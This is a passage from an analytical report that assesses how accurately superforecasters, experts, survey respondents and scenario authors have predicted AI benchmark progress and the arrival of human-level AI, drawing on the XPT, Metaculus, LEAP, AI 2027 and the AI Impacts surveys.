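The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the most elaborate of these projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, but superforecasters and experts still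 disagreed substantially at the end.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about what AI systems would achieve, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
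| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so this was closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

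The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect rapid progress.

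Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

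### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

The tournament's most important result for AI timelines is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks by 2100. Near-term accuracy is one of the few available proxies for the reliability of an AI timeline, so if the most accurate participants had mostly shared one view of the long-term future, other people would have had some reason to adopt it. Epoch AI similarly found little difference in accuracy between people who gave early and late dates for HLMI.

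The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Suppose true forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with some view about the future, but luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. Scores would then correlate with that view at only about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest correlation that a study of 169 people can reliably distinguish from zero. Few of the questions were about AI, so skill at predicting AI could have been even harder to detect. The tournament therefore doesn't show that near-term skill is useless for judging long-term forecasts, but it gives no reason to prefer anyone's date because of their score.

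The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which relies on one person's judgement instead of a disputed definition. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

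### Benchmark scores

Superforecasters had made similar mistakes in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and that superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind did so by the widest margins. The superforecasters' strong record on geopolitical questions did not extend to AI benchmarks. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the general forecasting crowd on Metaculus.

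A larger test on Metaculus shows that it matters which kinds of AI progress people are predicting. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for the site, with prize money, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the site's combined forecasts were biased towards fast or slow progress. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of each forecast's probability, a tenth in the next, and so on. The results for all the questions together were consistent with this.

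But the total combined errors in opposite directions. Benchmark scores tended to turn out higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of new machine learning papers turned out lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference. These overestimates may be weak evidence about AI progress. Prieto points out that the computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers over six months may depend on the conference calendar.

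The Metaculus forecasts were also not very informative. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the allowed answers scores zero. When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually much too optimistic. The true answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would be expected to fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

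In a survey by the publication AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
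| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents underestimated the Cybench score because they expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that could draw scrutiny to their safety practices. OpenAI's o3 model may have helped respondents by raising the best scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath while people were still answering.

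The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. Its early results show much larger underestimates. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed.

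A reader pointed out that the test behind that result had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added less to what AI systems had collectively shown they could do than its score suggests. The median forecast for 2026 was still clearly too low.

The panel also underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. Most participants expected the horizon at 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it had done so by April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

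The two groups gave very different forecasts for FrontierMath. The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, answered months later but predicted only 32 percent by the end of 2026. The surveys may have measured the score differently, but the gap suggests that a forecast can depend more on who answers than on how far ahead they look.

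### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project tested a whole scenario instead of separate questions. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates coding and then develops superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, the project estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, the pace was about 65 percent of the scenario's.

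The slowest areas included coding scores and the effect of AI on research. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The project also gave a low grade for how much AI was speeding up AI software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when the scenario began. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

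The overall grade depends on how the project combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so the project grouped predictions by category to keep computing from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's rise to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 84 percent, it would end about a year earlier. Forecasters who accept the same data can therefore get different dates depending on how they average it.

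The time-horizon grade has a similar problem. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the project's 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the project's original published graph, which contained an error, predicted. The project also graded the scenario's descriptive predictions itself and found most of them on pace. One was that companies would "frequently" update their models after training. A reader replied that the scenario never defined "frequently" and gave that prediction only a B or B-minus.

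Grading the scenario didn't produce a stable date. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that, at the observed pace and allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the scenario's takeoff would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August it put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, and in November it titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". When it graded the scenario, the project had also guessed that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

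### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His October 2026 article compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated this progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

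Todd used LEAP forecasts, a survey of AI researchers, his own earlier article and the AI 2027 scenario, so he didn't score every group on the same questions. The LEAP comparisons are the fairest, because experts, superforecasters and the public answered the same questions in advance. Company leaders are harder to compare, because they often make predictions in interviews without giving probabilities or defining their terms.

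His 2025 article gave figures for what AI might do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. Of five LEAP forecasts he scored, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. The errors he admits all make his original case for early AGI look stronger. He also chose which of his informal statements to treat as forecasts, so their scores are weaker evidence than those for the LEAP questions.

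Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates another bias, toward finding underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not too high. Todd counted his end-of-2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon and for AI companies' revenue as successes before the year was over. Early scoring can't explain his largest misses, though. He predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his figures AI had reached 53 percent a year earlier.

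Todd's most striking example is from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take several years to validate the result. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the proof holds up, the researchers' median estimate was about 28 years too late. But AI advanced unusually fast in mathematics, so this error doesn't show that their forecasts for other kinds of work were equally wrong.

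### Predictions by company leaders

Todd suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. That range is generous, since its upper end is three times the predicted time. Under the 30 percent rule that researchers used for older technology forecasts, a six-month prediction had to come true within about two months of the stated date.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in interviews that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The 90 percent prediction had not come true by September, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). Under Todd's rule, it would have had until September 2026. Even then, judging it would require deciding whether it referred to code at AI companies or to code everywhere, because programmers outside those companies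 may use AI much less.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this prediction as a miss, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. By August 2026, the site had settled five of its 12 forecasts and found only one correct. That forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was about a difficult test rather than work, and the XPT's superforecasters had thought it very unlikely. The site chooses the "loudest" public predictions, so its results aren't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

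### Test results and real-world use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later the profession was still growing. In an interview quoted by the conservative outlet Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he had overlooked that cheaper scans would lead hospitals to do more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time reading scans. He estimated that by 2026 US regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Even a correct forecast of what AI can do may therefore give the wrong date for its effect on jobs.

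Ten predictions for 2026, reviewed in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), show a similar divide between kinds of task. In each of five areas, the author had given AI about an 80 percent chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing a harder one. By mid-August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. They had also produced new mathematics that arguably met the harder mathematics prediction, although people doubted that they could write the papers well enough by themselves. But the author thought AI was clearly far from organising a 100-guest wedding, and found no good evidence that it could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish.

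Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten predictions would come true by the end of the year. By mid-August three had, or four if the mathematics paper counts. That count alone is little evidence that she had been too cautious. Partly because some of the remaining tasks seemed close to being achieved, she still judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected.

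In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Hanania thinks predictions that AI would improve quickly have clearly been correct, but asks why there is so little sign of the economic growth and job losses that people expected from predictions that it would transform the world. Todd also found no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026, but he and most other forecasters had predicted there would be none.

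Forecasters have underestimated some real-world effects of AI and overestimated others. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

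Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not how much of their work it can do. Someone forecasting HLMI also needs to know whether machines can do the remaining tasks, including those that are hard to test or involve other people. Errors in forecasts of revenue, public concern and benchmark scores are therefore different kinds of evidence, which a single average measure of optimism would hide.

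### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

Forecasts usually become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but the scored AI forecasts don't yet show how quickly. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between Metaculus questions that resolved less than a year after they closed and those that took around two years. Those horizons are close together, and an effect could still appear at ten or twenty years. Comparisons between projects don't isolate the effect of horizon either, because the projects also differed in their participants, questions and years covered.

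Even predictions one year ahead have a mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026) graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, though these grades don't measure calibration.

Longer forecasts take time to judge even when they make specific claims. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its eight major predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The predictions rated as on track may still fail, so only the one about open-source models had a clear result after two years.

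Scoring a forecast by its accuracy on a fixed date can also hide errors about timing. Todd predicted that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. If the score is near 97 percent in 2030, his forecast will look almost perfect, even though AI came close to that level more than three years earlier than he expected. Judging AI timelines from such scores therefore also requires checking when AI reached each level.

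### Should underestimates move the date earlier?

A forecaster who repeatedly underestimates benchmark scores should raise her next benchmark forecasts. Whether she should also expect human-level AI sooner depends on how she estimated its arrival date.

The AI Futures Project lengthens or shortens the time remaining in its scenario according to the pace of progress so far. If a forecaster expected human-level AI in 2040 and found in 2026 that everything she was tracking was moving 40 percent faster than she had predicted, the same method would cut the remaining 14 years to ten and move her date to 2036. But if only six of those 14 years depended on skills that benchmarks measure, and the other eight on problems that researchers would have to solve afterwards, then a 40 percent faster pace in the first part alone would move her date less than two years earlier.

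The forecaster who made the ten predictions for 2026 also declined to raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones automatically. She had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI systems, so progress on them may overstate progress on other work. People who think benchmarks reveal little about the remaining difficulties may have no reason to change the date after another surprisingly high score.

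Past forecasts haven't all erred in the same direction. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so correcting for its error would have moved its dates later. An adjustment based on one group's record can make another group's forecasts worse.

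Moving forecasters' newer dates earlier because their older forecasts were too slow could also count the same evidence twice, since some forecasters have already adjusted. Todd thinks he was too slow because he placed many forecasts halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he didn't recognise that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark could represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate. Other LEAP participants had also raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

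## How expert and crowd dates have moved

Repeating a survey question can show whether forecasters are converging on a date. If they are, later rounds should show narrower ranges and less disagreement, and nobody should be able to predict which way the next median will move. The longest such series comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

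AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys, and has kept most of the questions the same. The table gives the year by which the combined answers give each target a 50% chance of being reached. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio.

| When researchers answered | Who they were | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
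|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | About 700 authors from two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about fourteen months. AI Impacts calls that period eventful, and it included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew respondents only from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, while its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew from a much wider pool, so some of the jump may come from asking different people.

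AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so its newest date leaves out everything researchers learned in 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite.

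The full automation date has been less steady. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed, and then 48 years earlier in the next round. Part of that movement is probably noise, since it is hard to think of news that would have made full automation of labour seem so much further away without also changing the HLMI date.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In 2023 the dates for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart. AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI and others about full automation, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent gave contradictory answers. But both groups of researchers were large, so chance differences between them are very unlikely to explain the gap. Both definitions are also demanding, so HLMI isn't an obviously easier target. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts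 Survey* that "every task" in the HLMI definition is a very high bar and includes physical work.

A second experiment within the survey changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put that chance at 30 percent and reached 50 percent only at 40 years.

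The form of the question moved the date from about 2043 to about 2063, slightly more than the published HLMI date moved from 2016 to 2024. It had a similar effect for full automation. People who named years gave it a 10 percent chance within 40 years, while people who gave probabilities put the same chance within 50.

Someone who had already worked out a date would give roughly the same one however the question was worded. These results suggest that many respondents form a view when they read the question, and that the numbers in it influence them. The surveys are still useful. If a given wording shifts answers by about the same amount each time, the change between rounds is more informative than the date in any one round.

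The date also depends on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski instead takes the median probability and combines the two targets. His version of the 2023 results gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that a median is better than an average here, but he is moderately confident about combining the targets, partly because he found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the later one. The same set of answers can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the year by which experts give a 50 percent chance.

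The curve fitting mattered less. The curves that AI Impacts used have two adjustable numbers, so they can't always pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined results barely changed.

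### LEAP's date for AGI

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey round, so its results can't show whether individuals change their minds. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, tracks such changes by surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel began in June 2025 and should run through 2028. Its early members included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

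These professions had similar expectations. The institute compared pairs of expert groups on its early questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8 percent, not much more than the 5 percent expected by chance. The experts disagreed a great deal, but mostly with others in their own field. This makes the shortage of company researchers in the AI Impacts surveys a little less worrying, although only 20 people on LEAP worked for the five companies it counted as leading in AI.

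In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Compared with HLMI, this definition leaves out physical work and lets the system cost more than a person, but it sets a higher standard of performance.

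Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

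The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent (80 percent of 50 percent). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the forecast that assumes arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5 percent, which would be around 2057 if probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough figure, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

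The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement among experts. Experts disagreed widely on another LEAP question, about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

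In its first round of questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23 percent of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28 percent to choose slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

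A critic objected that the answers weren't probabilities, because someone who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30 whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure. Similarly, forecasting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote is different from giving them a 55 percent chance of winning. The question was also hard to answer for anyone who expected a clear-cut result. A panellist who gave unmistakably rapid progress a 51 percent chance and almost no progress a 49 percent chance could have written 51 or 100, depending on how they read the instructions.

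A co-author of the report defended the format at first. He cited research on questions settled by a group's later judgement, and said the format let the institute reward people for accuracy. After other readers made the same criticism, the institute rewrote the report and its public announcement to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

The critic also thought that the slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The same author, who said he was not giving the institute's official position, replied that the wording "best matching" allowed people who expected less progress to choose it anyway. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, which amazed another reader. If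 people read the same description so differently, two panellists who give the same answer may expect quite different futures.

The later AGI question also depends on what panellists will eventually think, but its 80 percent is an actual probability, the chance that a majority will agree. It is still a forecast of agreement, which might come some years after the first system meets the definition.

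### Dates that moved later

Between the AI Impacts round of December 2024 and the end of 2025, some prominent forecasters pushed their dates back. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project, whose April 2025 scenario had AI coding autonomously in 2027, though the project presented this as only one possibility. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and gave 2034 for superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

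The crowd on Metaculus seems to have done the same. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), a brief and not very careful overview, put the site's date for "strong AGI" at about November 2033 and noted that forecasters had moved it later. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032. Two dates can't establish a trend, and the first may have been out of date when ABC Money published it. Both are about 15 years earlier than the dates that LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave that spring, but the two groups answered different questions, since the Metaculus test includes robotics and doesn't depend on a panel's vote. People also choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who expect AGI soon may be more likely to.

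Forecasts normally drift somewhat later as time passes without AGI. LEAP's conditional forecast has a median of 2050 and puts a quarter of the probability before 2039. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, ruling out those earlier dates moves the median to about 2057, even if nothing else changes.

The AI Futures Project's date for autonomous coding moved by at least three years, which is more than drift alone would explain. Nine months without AGI would move a median nine months later under a constant hazard, and 18 months later under Laplace's rule. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, so he was also responding to evidence about the pace of progress.

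### The revisions of November 2026

Ten months later the same team moved its dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The team was reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, the team calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of its model's forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

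In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The team roughly defines this as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

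Others revised their forecasts at about the same time. Mowshowitz lists Christiano and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The following week, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks many of them were months overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, the November jump came more from forecasters updating slowly than from a sudden change in the world. But AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so confirmation from an outside evaluator is better evidence than the same claim from a company. Someone who had discounted the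 companies' statements could reasonably have waited for METR's findings before moving their forecast by several years.

People may also have moved their dates too far. Mowshowitz worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, the calculation that gave 1.7 would give only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

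### Have the medians moved predictably?

The HLMI median moved earlier in all three intervals between surveys. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern isn't strong evidence of bias. The rule that forecasters should expect their forecasts not to change on average also doesn't strictly apply to medians.

In 2016 the median forecast for HLMI was 2061, 45 years ahead. By the end of 2024 it was 2042, only 18 years ahead. If researchers had assumed a constant hazard (the same chance of arrival each year until HLMI arrives) and learned only that it hadn't arrived, their median would have moved to 2069. Under that assumption, the other things they learned brought the median forward by 27 years, although the published date moved by only 19.

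A single shared surprise could explain most of the published change, since about two thirds of it came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when nearly every AI researcher saw what the new language models could do. Slow updating could also explain some of it, because people who adjust only partly to new evidence will keep moving in the same direction later. The further five-year shift between October 2023 and December 2024 would fit that explanation. But AI also improved during those months, and the survey can't separate late reactions to earlier results from prompt reactions to new ones.

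LEAP's repeat question is a better test because the Forecasting Research Institute could compare new answers from 264 experts and superforecasters with their earlier ones. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Most participants (74 percent) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one. Many individuals lowered their ratings even though the average rose, and it would have been hard to predict how any one person's answer would change.

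The direction of revisions has been no easier to predict among the forecasters who revise most often. The AI Impacts medians had moved to earlier dates, but the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in January 2026 and had moved them earlier again by November. Such a reversal can be rational, because Kokotajlo's 80% interval had spanned more than twenty years, and a forecaster that uncertain can reasonably move a date by several years in either direction.

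Traders have forecast the result of one of these surveys at least once. In the prediction market *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, they gave a 69 percent chance that the next survey would put full automation of labour after 2080. The survey's answer was 2098. The traders knew that earlier rounds had given 2138, 2164 and 2116, so they could get this right by expecting the experts to change their minds only moderately, without knowing anything about when machines will be able to do every job.

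### Have the intervals narrowed?

An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom allows a rough comparison over about a decade. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), first came out in 2016, but the years respondents could choose from started in 2012. They asked four groups of experts when HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. To meet their definition, a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The overall median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and each group's median for a 50 percent chance fell between 2040 and 2050.

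Medians are safer to compare than averages because a few respondents gave extremely distant dates, and the menu allowed years as late as 5000. Those answers raised the average date for even odds to 2081, 41 years later than the median, and the standard deviation to 153 years.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI were 10, 28 and 63 years ahead, counting from 2012. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the respondents asked to name years gave medians of 5, 20 and 50 years. The range from 10 to 90 percent shrank from 53 years to 45, but it grew from 1.9 to about 2.3 times the wait for a 50 percent chance. So researchers thought HLMI was closer, but they were no surer of the date relative to its distance. This is a weak test, because the stricter definition in 2023 may have added to their uncertainty.

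The pooled forecast in 2023 was wider still. AI Impacts' method gave HLMI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and an 80 percent chance by 2110, so the middle 60 percent of the probability spanned 79 years. For full automation, the chance did not reach 80 percent until 2843. LEAP's 26-year range is much narrower, but it covers only the middle half, and the question excluded every date after 2100.

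The November update is narrower than the previous forecast, with much of its probability on a single year. But the forecasters had previously treated the evidence behind the change as very unlikely, and they hadn't settled on an explanation for what their model got wrong. The narrower range will deserve more trust if their next few revisions stay inside it.

### Have people come closer together?

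In 2023, AI researchers disagreed with one another about as much as the typical researcher was unsure of their own forecast. Among those who named years, the middle 70 percent of answers for when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50 percent likely to have arrived ranged from 7 to 50 years, a spread of 43 years. The median respondent put 45 years between a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of HLMI. For full automation, the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from 20 to 200 years.

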